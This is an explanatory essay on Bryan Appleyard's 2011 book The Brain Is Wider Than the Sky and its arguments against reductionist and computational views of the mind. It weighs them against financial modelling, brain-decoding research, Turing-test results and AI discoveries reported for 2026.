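# Bryan Appleyard's The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky (2011) and its case against machine views of the mind

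## What is the book, and which views of the mind does it oppose?

*The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky*, subtitled *Why Simple Solutions Don't Work in a Complex World*, is a 2011 book by the British journalist Bryan Appleyard. It is a polemic about what people lose when scientists, engineers and companies treat the human mind as simple. Appleyard doubts that brain science is close to explaining the mind or that engineers will soon build its equal. He also objects to everyday technology that sorts people into options and categories. He thinks art gives a truer picture of what people are.

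Appleyard wrote about science, technology and the arts for the Sunday Times. He had earlier worked at The Times, as assistant financial editor from 1978 and deputy arts editor from 1981, according to the reference entry *Appleyard, Bryan (Edward)*. He has won Feature Writer of the Year at the British Press Awards three times, according to his agent's biography page, RCW Literary Agency's *Bryan Appleyard*.

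Appleyard's quarrel with science was nearly twenty years old by 2011. *Understanding the Present: Science and the Soul of Modern Man* (1992) traces the rise of science from Galileo's telescope in 1609 and accuses it of "appalling spiritual damage" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). It argues that science governs modern life but gives no guidance on how to live. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened his review, *His Father The Engineer*, by remarking on how widespread distrust of science and technology had become in the prosperous English-speaking countries. Artificial intelligence was already part of Appleyard's argument. In his review of the book, Scott London (1997) found Appleyard especially wary of physicists who hoped for a "Theory of Everything" and of researchers working on "conscious" machines.

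The later book makes a narrower complaint, about simplification, and its tone is less hostile. The National's review, *The Brain is Wider than the Sky*, describes Appleyard as a gadget enthusiast who doesn't want readers to throw out their iPads.

### Form and order

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the hardback in London on 10 November 2011, according to the Books2Africa catalogue, and the paperback on 27 September 2012. The book has 280 pages, with references and an index, according to the Wellcome Collection's library record. The publisher describes it on Hachette's page for *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky* (2012) as part memoir, part reportage and part cultural analysis.

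Appleyard writes in his prologue, as quoted by a Goodreads reader, that the book "is about, in roughly this order, neuroscience, machines, and art." In the first chapter he describes his view of modern science and introduces the complex systems the subtitle refers to. He discusses computer models of financial markets about two thirds of the way through. Chapters 11 and 12 are about creativity and where new ideas come from, and in the closing pages he presents art as the mind's best answer to the problem of its own existence.

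The book's reporting ranges widely. Anthony Daniels (2011), in *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky by Bryan Appleyard*, a review for the Spectator, mentions interviews with prominent neuroscientists and a session in a brain scanner. Helen Lewis-Hasteley (2012), in *We are not gadgets*, her New Statesman review, adds a visit to Microsoft in the 1990s and discussions of a drawing by the painter David Hockney and of why interviews with actors are so boring. Some of this material was years old when the book came out, and Appleyard drew on past interviews, according to The National.

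For most of the other famous names, the evidence comes from readers' reviews. One Goodreads reviewer says Appleyard met Bill Gates of Microsoft, Eric Schmidt of Google and James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that the Earth regulates itself much like an organism. Another lists Hockney and Paul Wilmott, a financial mathematician, among the book's examples but doesn't make clear whether Appleyard interviewed either of them for it.

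### The title

The book's title comes from a poem Emily Dickinson wrote in about 1862. Each of its three stanzas measures the brain against something vast. In the first, the brain is wider than the sky because "The one the other will contain / With ease - and You - beside", as Lewis-Hasteley quotes it. A person can hold the whole sky in thought and still have room for whoever is standing under it. In the second stanza the brain is deeper than the sea, which it absorbs as a sponge does a bucket, and in the third it is exactly the weight of God.

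Gerald Edelman, an American neuroscientist and Nobel laureate, had used the same line before Appleyard for his own book about the brain, *Wider than the Sky: The Phenomenal Gift of Consciousness* (2004). Edelman wanted a causal account of consciousness that would show how the firing of nerve cells gives rise to sensations, thoughts and emotions. His theory, neural Darwinism, treats the brain as a population of competing groups of cells. Experience strengthens the connections within and between groups whose activity proves useful and lets others weaken, roughly as natural selection favours some animals over others.

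Dickinson's line has been used as the title of a book that tried to explain consciousness scientifically and of one by Appleyard, who thinks no such explanation will ever be complete. The poem suits both books because Dickinson chose the name of the physical organ, when she could have written "mind" or "soul", and then gave that organ room for the sky, the sea and perhaps God.

### The terms of the dispute

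People who hold one of the views Appleyard attacks often hold the others, but a person can accept one and reject another. Several of the arguments about his book depend on distinguishing between these views.

Reductionism is the view that a thing's parts, their arrangement, and their interactions explain the whole. A mechanic who reasons this way would say that a bicycle moves because the pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the rear wheel, with nothing left to explain. Appleyard uses the word for a cruder view, that a whole is only the sum of its parts. That view leaves out arrangement, so it doesn't account for the difference between a bicycle and a box of its unassembled parts. An objection to the cruder view may therefore not apply to the mechanic's.

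Materialism is the view that everything real is physical, including minds. To a materialist, a headache is only an event in the nervous system, which fits the fact that a tablet can stop it. Materialism does not imply that science will one day explain every thought. Most people believe the weather is wholly physical, but nobody expects a forecast for a particular afternoon next year.

The computational view of mind goes further, holding that thinking is information processing, which a suitable machine could also do. When two friends split a restaurant bill, one in her head and the other on a phone, both work from the same figures to the same answer. On this view, recognising a face or planning a holiday is the same sort of process, but larger and more intricate.

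Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whom Appleyard takes as a chief opponent, set out a version of this view in an interview published just over a year after the book, Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013). His theory concerns the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which evolved with mammals and by his figure makes up 80% of the human brain. He said that all of it runs the same algorithm, a procedure for recognising patterns, though he acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes different regions run different algorithms. The theory would appeal to an engineer because, if one procedure accounts for most of what the brain does, anyone who finds it and runs it on enough hardware has most of a mind. Like Appleyard, Kurzweil considered emotion important. He called humour and the convincing expression of love the cutting edge of human intelligence, and he expected machines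 to reach the human level by 2029.

Materialists can reject the computational view. Edelman, for example, thought consciousness was wholly a product of the physical brain but denied that the brain works like a computer.

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Appleyard defines emergence more strictly, as the things a system can do that nobody could predict from its parts. Traffic jams arguably don't meet his definition, since engineers can reproduce them on a computer from a few rules about how individual drivers brake and accelerate. Much of the disagreement between Appleyard and his critics is about whether minds meet it.

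The contrast between complex and complicated gives the book its subtitle. A complicated thing has many steps but follows fixed rules, like a washing machine, which a technician with the manual can predict and repair. A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. Rush-hour traffic is complex: if a radio station announces a quiet back road, drivers who hear the announcement fill it. Appleyard drew the distinction in a November 2011 talk at the RSA, a London society that hosts public lectures. According to one listener's notes, titled *The Brain is Wider than the Sky* (2012), he called a system merely complicated when it has more steps than a person can keep in mind at once, such as an automated telephone menu. He described human beings as complex and warned that a complex system responds badly to a merely complicated one.

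A Goodreads reviewer lists rice farming in Bali among the book's cases. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing had already made it well known among people who study complex systems. Balinese farmers share irrigation water through a network of temples, whose calendars set when each group of fields is flooded, planted or left fallow. In the 1970s planners urged the farmers to ignore the calendars and plant as often as they could. Water ran short and pests multiplied, because the shared fallow periods had been starving the pests over wide areas at once. Each field looked able to bear an extra crop on its own, but the planners' simple rule ignored how the fields affected one another.

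The last term is the singularity, a predicted moment when machines that improve themselves pass human intelligence. Boyden (2009), in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, describes machines that devise cleverer machines, which then do the same, until change is so fast that nobody can picture the society beyond it. Kurzweil dated the moment to 2045. The idea is much older than he is. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* places him in a line of prophets that includes the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. There was little agreement on what would follow the singularity. In 2011 Time magazine listed several theories, among them that people would merge with the machines, live for ever as software, or be killed by them.

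### Three targets and a thesis

According to the publisher's description on Hachette's page, the book's first target is the claim, encouraged by brain scanners, that neuroscientists are close to solving the problem of the mind. The description pairs this with an older claim from genetics, that people are nothing more than their genes. Both claims are reductionist in Appleyard's sense because each treats a part of the person, a pattern of brain activity or a stretch of DNA, as the whole. In its notice for Appleyard's talk, the RSA (2011) asked whether a scanner could ever capture human consciousness.

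His second target is technology that pushes people to be simpler. In a passage quoted by The National, Appleyard writes that new technologies first seduce people and then "demand that we become more 'machine readable'". People do this briefly when they choose a reason that only nearly fits from a drop-down list. The publisher's description applies the phrase to telephone menus that turn callers into a series of options and social networks that reduce their members to purchases and preferences.

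Another view is that "human equivalent" computers will do people's thinking for them. As Lewis-Hasteley reports the argument, the latest scientific model of the mind is a giant network, rather like the internet, so people are tempted to believe that enough computing power could simulate consciousness. The reasoning is to estimate how many calculations a brain performs, build a machine that performs as many, and conclude that the machine can think. Such estimates are given in petaflops, a unit Appleyard explains in the book, with one petaflop equal to a thousand trillion calculations a second. The conclusion follows only if thinking is calculation, so the argument already assumes the computational view. The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, sets a different standard of equivalence that ignores what goes on inside the machine. A machine passes if a questioner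 cannot reliably tell it from a person in a text conversation.

Lewis-Hasteley also connects the second target to the third. People have spent decades trying to make machines in their own image, and Appleyard asks whether, having failed, they are now reshaping themselves to fit the machines they have. Daniels's list of mistakes also begins with the beliefs that science can fully explain human beings and that better gadgets must mean better lives, but its third is the belief that experts can describe, and so control, infinitely complex systems. Appleyard's example of this third mistake is the financial crisis, which he blames on gifted young mathematicians who mistook their equations for an understanding of markets.

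Appleyard argues that human beings are complex by nature, so simple accounts of them fail, whether they come from a laboratory, a marketing database or a designer of artificial minds. In his view, science has brought people no nearer to understanding themselves and never will, because no physical description can fully capture the quality and richness of an inner life. According to Daniels's summary, Appleyard adds that it would be horrific if one could. He also thinks simple accounts do damage, because people who accept them begin to behave like the simplified people they describe. He holds that art and literature show people to themselves in ways that machines cannot, and so, in the publisher's paraphrase, society should listen to art before it listens to technocrats.

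## Why does Appleyard think a mind is more than a mechanism?

Appleyard draws his arguments from the science of complex systems, brain scans and the experience of having a new idea. In this dispute, a mechanism is something whose parts, working together, account for everything it does.

### Complexity

Appleyard's argument from complexity runs roughly as follows.

1. A complex system, such as a human body, does things that none of its parts can do.
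2. Nobody could predict some of these things from the parts, because they are more than the parts' properties added together.
3. Reductionism, in Appleyard's sense, allows a whole nothing beyond that sum.
4. So reductionism is false, and simple-minded materialism is in trouble too.

Few scientists hold the view that this argument refutes. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon atoms, yet diamond cuts glass and graphite rubs off on paper. Each atom in diamond bonds to four neighbours in a rigid lattice, while each atom in graphite bonds to three in a flat sheet, and the sheets slide over one another. A chemist who explains the difference this way explains a whole by its parts and their arrangement. She can also ignore most of the detail, because a diamond stays just as hard if two of its atoms change places. A theory of hardness can therefore treat a vast number of slightly different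 arrangements as one.

Appleyard conflates two claims in his point about prediction. Ontological reductionism is the claim that the parts, their arrangement and their interactions determine what the whole is like. If that is true, two stones that match atom for atom cannot differ in hardness. Epistemological reductionism is the much stronger claim that someone who knows the parts can always explain and predict the whole. Carbon gives a reason to doubt it. Chemists had understood the carbon atom well for decades when, in 1985, a team found that sixty of them can form a hollow ball. The discovery surprised most chemists, but none concluded that the ball contained anything besides carbon.

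The nerve cells in a brain could determine every thought a person has, even if nobody can ever calculate what those billions of cells will do next. Unpredictability is therefore weak evidence that anything else is involved.

Appleyard could concede all this and keep most of his case. His subtitle is about simple solutions, which fail whenever nobody can in practice predict how people will respond, whatever determines the response. The neuroscientist Raymond Tallis has another reply, which George Walden, a former British minister for science, quotes in Standpoint's *Beware the Fausts of Neuroscience*. Tallis argues that even if brain activity fully explained sensations, neuroscience would leave out the human world that hundreds of millions of brains have made together. A banknote buys lunch because of what other people will do with it, and examining the buyer's brain would not reveal that.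 This is a good argument against looking for a whole person in one brain, but an ontological reductionist can accept it by counting the other people among the parts.

### The models before the 2008 crash

Appleyard's main example of people mistaking a model for the system it describes is the financial crisis. Daniels met the same confidence at the height of the boom, when people in New York told him that clever young men had found ways to invest in derivatives that could only make money. He could not see how pooling bad loans would turn them into good ones unless the defaults "occurred at random rather than together".

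Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show how much depended on that condition. In a simple case, a bank pools two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim bears the first loss, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. This happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) if the defaults are unrelated. If the bonds always default together, it happens 10% of the time, and the senior claim is as risky as a single bond. Banks could do the same with more bonds, or collect the junior claims from several pools and divide those again.

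| Claim | Chance of default if bonds fail independently | Chance of default if all bonds fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 10% |
| Senior claim on three bonds | 0.1% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two pooled junior claims | 3.6% | 10% |

Someone who wrongly assumes independence understates the senior claim's risk tenfold with two bonds and a hundredfold with three. Real loans lie between independence and perfect correlation, but the rating agencies had to estimate where, and small mistakes grew at each round of pooling. Coval and colleagues report that the agencies later cut 27 of 30 similar claims, which Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007, from the top rating to "junk".

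The crash supports Appleyard's warning about simple solutions better than it supports his case against reductionism. The models failed because they contained wrong assumptions about how the loans would interact, and economists could later explain the failure by examining those interactions. Appleyard's account of science obscures this because it treats computer modelling as a third scientific method, alongside observation and experiment, and leaves out theory. But a computer model is a theory run on a computer, and more computing power won't correct a false assumption in it.

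The modellers were also less naive than Appleyard suggests. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) examines the Gaussian copula, the standard method for estimating how likely loans are to default together. It draws on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", who build such models. Five quants gave an opinion of the copula before the crisis, and four of those opinions were negative. One quant called it "fundamentally flawed", and two of the critics had made important technical contributions to it.

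Nearly all of them kept using it anyway. It gave banks a common way to communicate prices, and the banks' own accountants and risk controllers relied on it. A trader who chose a very different model might not get credit for a deal's expected profit on the day of the deal, and bonuses depended on such profits. So a market can rely on a bad model even when the people using it don't believe in it. This is arguably more worrying than Appleyard's story, in which the young men wrongly trusted their equations.

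### In the scanner

According to Lewis-Hasteley, Appleyard went into an fMRI scanner to see whether creativity could be mapped. These scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells, and software shows these changes as coloured patches on a picture of the brain. While inside, Appleyard volunteered to recall painful memories and described learning of his father's death.

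The Dish's *MRI Memories* quotes an account in which Appleyard writes that his proprioceptive system, the sense by which people know where their arms are in the dark, was very active as he told the story. The result puzzled the neuroscientist, who could not see why the memory should involve movement. Appleyard decided that the scan had picked up his feeling of jumping out of his body when he heard the news, and he was "impressed by what a giant magnet found in my head."

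In a passage from the book that Standpoint quotes, he is more guarded about the "blotches and streaks" in the pictures. His reasoning there comes to this:

1. A scan shows that certain parts of the brain are active while a person has a certain experience.
2. That activity might cause the experience, result from it or merely accompany it.
3. The picture does not settle which, so it does not explain the experience.

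One objection is that neuroscientists have methods other than scanning. They can stimulate a region and ask what the patient feels, or study people who have lost that region to a stroke. Both methods help to distinguish brain activity that causes an experience from activity that accompanies it, so the argument shows a limit of this kind of scan. Appleyard's reading of his own scan also shows how easily people can find meaning in such images. He already knew the memory and searched it for something that fitted the scan. If the scan had shown activity in the visual areas, he could have matched that to his memory of the room.

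The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore told Appleyard that the field's equipment was still at the stage of Galileo's telescope. That calls for modesty about present claims, but it is a poor reason for pessimism, since Galileo used his telescope to find four moons circling Jupiter.

The best reply on Appleyard's behalf is that even excellent equipment might give scientists the wrong kind of result for explaining experience. They can look for correlates, which are brain activity that goes with an experience, and try to decode that activity to work out what someone is hearing, seeing or thinking. But they could get very good at decoding and still have no explanation of why the activity feels the way it does, or like anything at all.

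Research on decoding language from the brain has advanced a good deal since Appleyard's scan. Much of it uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's faint magnetic fields from outside the head at intervals of thousandths of a second. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a task in which people listen to speech or read, and a program tries to identify each word using only the recording and the time they perceived it. On a measure that keeps common words from dominating the score, the program reached 22.3% accuracy when it decoded words jointly and 9.5% when it decoded each word separately. The higher figure should be treated with caution because the researchers found that overlapping stretches of recording reveal how long each word lasted, and a program can use that clue without learning anything from the brain.

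*Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a similar test, based on more than 100 hours of recordings, in which a program ranks the word a person heard among fifty candidates. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. Whole sentences are much harder to decode. According to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), the best reported word error rate for sentences from recordings made outside the skull is 88%, or nearly nine errors for every ten words. Electrodes implanted in the head pick up a clearer signal because they are closer to the cells. *The 2025 PNPL Competition* (2025) cites an error rate of 25.6% for one such system, though it had a vocabulary of only 50 words.

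These systems rely on correlates to decode to a limited degree, but none of them explains an experience. A program that identifies the word "sky" has learned which signals tend to go with which words, and it would produce the same output whether or not hearing the word felt like anything to the listener. The MEG programs also decode words that people have just heard or read, which is very different from decoding the private memory of a father's death. Their accuracy improves when researchers average several recordings, but a passing thought happens only once and so provides only one recording.

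The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) accepts that conscious experience depends on brain activity, but argues that we also need principles that connect the two in an illuminating way. Appleyard is right that a scan does not supply those principles, but that doesn't show that nobody will find them, or that experience comes from somewhere other than the brain. Frank Wilson, responding to Appleyard's account in The Dish, compared the brain to a telephone receiver, which carries a conversation without containing either speaker. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the fact that brain damage can change a person's memories and character, since a cracked receiver may distort a caller's voice but doesn't change the caller.

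### Where new ideas come from

Appleyard's argument from creativity starts from how creation feels to the person doing it.

1. To scientists and artists alike, a new idea seems to come from nowhere, often after they have stopped trying.
2. If materialism is true, everything that happens belongs to a chain of causes going back at least to the Big Bang.
3. Everything in such a chain is already contained in what came before, so nothing in it can be truly new.
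4. People do have new ideas, so the materialist account of the mind is in danger.

Appleyard even suggests that the new thing may exist before anyone thinks of it, though perhaps not in this world.

Most psychologists would look for the source of such ideas in the person's own brain. Someone who can't remember an actor's name might give up, start washing the dishes and remember it ten minutes later. The natural explanation is that their brain kept working on the problem after their attention had moved on. A composer's melody could arrive in much the same way. The feeling that an idea came from nowhere is good evidence that the person didn't see where it came from, but it doesn't show that the idea had no source in the brain, because an idea produced outside awareness would feel the same.

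The claim about causes is mistaken because something can have a cause without having existed before. A baby's face comes partly from its parents' genes, but nobody has seen that face before. A universe that runs entirely on cause and effect can keep producing new things, because later arrangements of matter differ from earlier ones. Computers are a clearer example, since every step a program takes has a physical cause, yet programs can now find mathematical proofs that no person had found.

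A fair reply to the first objection is that the term "unconscious processing" identifies roughly where the work happens but explains little about how a mind makes an unusual connection, or how it picks out the one good idea from a hundred useless ones. A theory of creativity would have to explain both. Appleyard could also say that by "new" he means something the past had not determined. But chance alone would satisfy that definition, and a melody composed by rolling dice would hardly be a better example of creativity. He seems to want the idea to originate with the person rather than with the chain of causes.

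### Who is being deluded?

In a 2014 essay for the New Statesman, Appleyard complained that neuroscientists kept making two claims beyond their competence: that the conscious self is an illusion, and that there is no free will. He thought he could dismiss the first by asking, "if the self is an illusion, who is being deluded?"

Appleyard's question works against anyone who denies that there are experiences, because an illusion has to appear to someone. But people who call the self an illusion usually deny something narrower, such as a single inner owner who watches every experience and gives the orders. They can answer that the one deluded is the whole human being, whose brain gives her a misleading picture of how she works. For example, most people feel that they see the whole of a room sharply at once, when only a small central patch of their vision is sharp, and they can be wrong about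 this and still exist. The question therefore shows that there is a subject, but not whether that subject is a mechanism.

Appleyard's argument about free will was a reply to Patrick Haggard of University College London, who had said that a neuroscientist has "got to be a determinist". Haggard reasoned that the brain's electrical and chemical events obey physical laws, so a person could not have done otherwise under identical circumstances. Appleyard replied that the evidence was dubious or misread, and that the scientists had not grasped how hard free will is to define. His point about definition is a good one. People can have free will in a world of physical laws if it means acting on their own reasons without coercion. But if it means being able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, determinism excludes it by definition, and no brain experiment is needed to show this.

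He added that the self and free will underlie all human discourse, including science, so anyone who seriously gave them up would become a "zombie" outside society. That may well be true of how people have to talk and live, but it is weaker evidence that the self and free will exist, since people might be unable to do without a false belief.

### A permanent limit?

None of these arguments establishes Appleyard's boldest conclusion, that science will never explain the mind. Daniels shares his doubts about what neuroscience has achieved, but warns against predicting what it cannot do. By his account, Lord Kelvin declared that physics could go no further just before its greatest advances in a century. The surgeon Sir John Erichsen said the same of surgery just before antisepsis transformed it, and another famous surgeon, Lord Moynihan, repeated the mistake half a century later.

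These cases show why it is risky to conclude that a stalled field is finished. They are less effective against an argument that something is impossible in principle. The laws of thermodynamics rule out a perpetual motion machine, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Appleyard has no comparable law or proof about the mind. He comes closest when he remarks of the scan that perhaps "the one thing the self-conscious mind cannot know is itself", but he offers this only as an alternative to science answering the question one day. It is also unclear why a mind studying itself would be a problem, since neuroscientists mostly study other people's brains. The gap between describing brain activity and explaining how it feels is a better reason for doubt, but philosophers disagree about whether that gap is permanent.

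Defenders of the computational view would add that Appleyard's doubts about comparing minds with computers depend on what a computer is. In the broad sense, anything that turns inputs into outputs by some procedure computes, and very different objects can do that. A slide rule multiplies numbers when someone moves one marked strip along another. A brain might also compute in its own way, even though, unlike a desktop computer, it has no central processor and seems to store memories in the same connections that do its work.

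Scientists still disagree about whether a mind is more than a mechanism. Matassi, Martinez and Mishra (2023), who edited the collection *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, write there that "machine" and "computer" both need updated definitions. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap titled their chapter *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, and in the subtitle they call the matter one of semantics. The editors say three other chapters describe properties that make the human mind essentially impossible to imitate. In another chapter, Romain Brette asks who is supposed to program the brain. A defender of the computational view could answer that evolution and learning do.

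However, if computing is defined so broadly that every orderly change counts, a falling stone computes its own path, and calling the brain a computer tells us almost nothing about it. The computational view becomes informative when someone specifies which procedure the brain follows, as Kurzweil tried to do for the neocortex, because neuroscientists can then check whether brains follow it.

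## What does he say machines do to people, and was he right about artificial minds?

Appleyard thought computers were already changing the people who used them. The book's main idea came to him on the telephone, according to the listener's notes on his 2011 RSA talk, *The Brain is Wider than the Sky*. He was working through an automated menu and hating it, while a recorded voice told him he was valuable.

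### The telephone menu

Suppose a woman rings her late husband's bank to close his account. She wants the house insurance payment to go out first, and she doesn't know whether the insurer will honour a policy in his name. The phone menu has options for balances, lost cards, payments and new accounts. In Appleyard's terms, the menu is merely complicated while her problem is complex, because the insurance lapses if she closes the account today and other payments go out too if she waits. She presses the key for payments, which covers perhaps a quarter of what she wants, and saves the rest for a person, if she reaches one.

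The bank has made her simplify her problem so that it doesn't have to work to understand her. That is a fair complaint about many companies, but it isn't especially about machines, since paper forms have the same effect. A menu also lets people with simple problems pay a bill at midnight. Appleyard's larger claim is that callers carry the habit of simplifying beyond the call. In the listener's wording, he asked whether each member of the audience was "a computer compliant citizen". The RSA, in its notice for the evening, asked whether people love their machines so much that they "risk becoming more like them". One bad phone call can't show this, because a woman who has spent ten minutes thinking in menu options may go straight back to thinking in sentences when she hangs up.

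Unlike a phone menu, a data profile doesn't require the person's cooperation. In the talk, Appleyard complained that companies could mine people's web histories until the companies "know" people better than they know themselves, and that phones constantly send their owners' locations to Apple, for use in selling them things.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If a company can predict what a person will do better than she can, she is less unpredictable than he maintains, but if it predicts badly, it hardly knows her. Appleyard could answer that the predictions are narrow. A bookseller may correctly predict that a customer will buy a book about roses without knowing that her mother grew them. He could also answer that people become predictable by repeatedly choosing from lists that companies have drawn up for them. Researchers could test this second answer by checking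 whether people's choices narrow the longer they use such a service.

Appleyard also thought that devices train people to pay attention in short bursts, so that someone reading a long text wants only to get to the point, even though its mood may have been the reason to read it.

The complaint about menus is partly out of date. Companies used fixed options because the computers of 2011 were poor at understanding ordinary speech. A language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, can process the widow's whole problem in her own words. Whether she is better off depends on what the bank lets the program do next. If it can only cancel a payment or refuse to, the bank still reduces her problem to two options, but later in the call.

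### Have people become easier to fool?

In the same talk, Appleyard suggested that a computer might soon pass the Turing test without having become smart, because people had become dumb. *Vigilant against the post-human future*, a 2013 blog post, attributes much the same idea to the book. In the post's words, the digital world is "conspiring to reduce human capabilities" so that digital versions look equal or superior.

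This idea draws heavily on Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, virtual reality pioneer and sharp critic of Silicon Valley. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier argued that when a machine seems intelligent, the person judging it may have lowered her standards. Appleyard acknowledged his influence in a Spectator essay, *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence* (2014). He took from Lanier the example of Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz Jeopardy!. IBM advertised Watson as a breakthrough in artificial intelligence, but Lanier called it "a new phrase-based search engine". Appleyard also repeated Lanier's warning that such talk encourages people to think of computers as people and of people as computers. He concluded that people could make the singularity more likely by making themselves more stupid.

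An old program called MGonz, which traded insults with people, fits this argument. *Mind vs. Machine* (2011) explains why abuse worked so well. In an exchange of insults, each remark responds only to the one before, so a program can take part without remembering anything earlier. Anyone it provokes into this is conversing as simply as it does, and "of course it can pass the Turing Test". The person has made the machine's task easier. But someone who loses her temper for ten minutes hasn't become stupid, and Appleyard claimed that the change in people was lasting.

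If people had become easy to fool in general, simple programs should do well against them. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether people could tell programs from humans. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human in half its rounds.

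The oldest system Jones and Bergen tested was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It follows hand-written rules, many of which turn a remark into a question, so a complaint about a job might prompt it to ask how long the job has been a worry. The others were the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. Jones and Bergen gave some of the models little more than an instruction to convince the judge they were human. Others also got the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

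| Program | Rounds won against undergraduates | Rounds won against Prolific workers | Rounds won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges could often tell a person from a weaker program, since they picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four. But they preferred GPT-4.5 with its persona to real people almost as often, and that difference must come from the programs. Jones and Bergen also mention earlier experiments of this type in which people caught older language models more than 90% of the time, and people can't have declined that steeply in a couple of years.

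Still, the experiment doesn't entirely refute Appleyard. It has no judges from 1966 or 1990 to compare with, so it can't show whether people have become duller. GPT-4.5 won by playing a teenager who types four words at a time and doesn't try very hard, which is rather close to what he was complaining about. It did much worse without that persona. Perhaps typed small talk has come to reveal so little of a person that there is less to imitate. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because ELIZA would then have done better.

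The judges' methods also matter, because they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12%. Saying something bizarre or telling the other party to ignore its instructions exposed the programs more often, but few judges tried it. Some judges mistook ELIZA for the human, giving reasons such as "I don't think AI would be so rude". Their mistake was understandable, because they had learned that modern chatbots are polite, and ELIZA is a much older program that isn't.

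### The case against the singularity

According to the listener's summary of the 2011 talk, Appleyard said that if the singularity is an endpoint, it must be hell, because people would disappear into a device that does not capture what it is to be human. This is a reason not to want the singularity, but it doesn't affect whether it will happen. The objection also assumes that the device would leave something out. Someone who accepts the computational view would say that a good enough copy of a mind leaves out nothing, so the objection is only as strong as Appleyard's case against that view.

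His arguments about whether it will happen come from the two essays of 2014. In the New Statesman he reviewed the record of professional forecasters. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Appleyard dates this to 1956, though histories of the field usually give 1965. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". Appleyard also cites failed predictions from other fields, such as Paul Ehrlich's claim that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

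The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust dates, especially from people who are selling something, but it gives little reason to think that the predicted thing will never happen. Inventors promised flying machines for centuries before anyone built one that worked, and their failures were no guide to whether flight was possible. Appleyard concluded too much from the record when he wrote that "judging by past futurologies, none of these things is likely to happen". That is also a forecast, and he made it by extending a trend, much as Kurzweil does. Kurzweil's dates have not arrived yet.

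Both essays compare the singularity to the Rapture, when some American Protestants believe God will take the saved up to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer. Appleyard calls the singularity "the Rapture for geeks". In both stories, the event is close, divides history in two, and lets the lucky ones escape death. The Spectator essay also mentions the Terasem Movement, whose creed includes the line "Death is optional", and says that some religious groups have adopted the singularity as part of God's plan.

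The likeness is real and quite funny, but it doesn't bear on whether the prediction is true. A patient may await a new drug with something like religious fervour, and the drug will work or fail regardless. The comparison might explain why people go on believing after a forecast fails, or why they don't ask for much evidence in the first place, which is a reason to look at the evidence without their enthusiasm.

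Appleyard had a better point about the evidence itself. He quotes Andrew Blake, then head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, in the Spectator: "There is no scientific basis for any of this." Appleyard argues that the only model for runaway progress is the growing power of computer chips, and that even if this growth continues "there is no reason to think it will lead to real machine intelligence". This logic is right. A pocket calculator that ran a million times faster still couldn't write a letter. Someone also had to find the right sort of program. In the years around his essay, researchers were finding one, the large neural network, which learns from examples and kept improving as they gave it more data and computing power. Appleyard was right that faster chips weren't enough on their own, but much of what had been missing was computing power.

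### The record by late 2026

"We are nowhere near creating a thinking machine," Appleyard wrote in the New Statesman. Twelve years later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries by its models, in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical discovery is a proof of Christopher Sogge's 1991 conjecture about how waves focus. A wave can pile up into a very sharp peak, but Sogge conjectured that such peaks are brief, so the wave is much smoother at a typical moment than at its worst. In *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, Yang (2026) reports that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026. By the next day, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer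 checks each step. The proof also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya and restriction conjectures, which follow from Sogge's.

According to Yang, the key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed. Anyone who shares Appleyard's view that no mechanism can produce truly new ideas has to explain why that equation isn't one. In computer science, the models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logical puzzles must take to solve. Hundreds of papers had relied on it.

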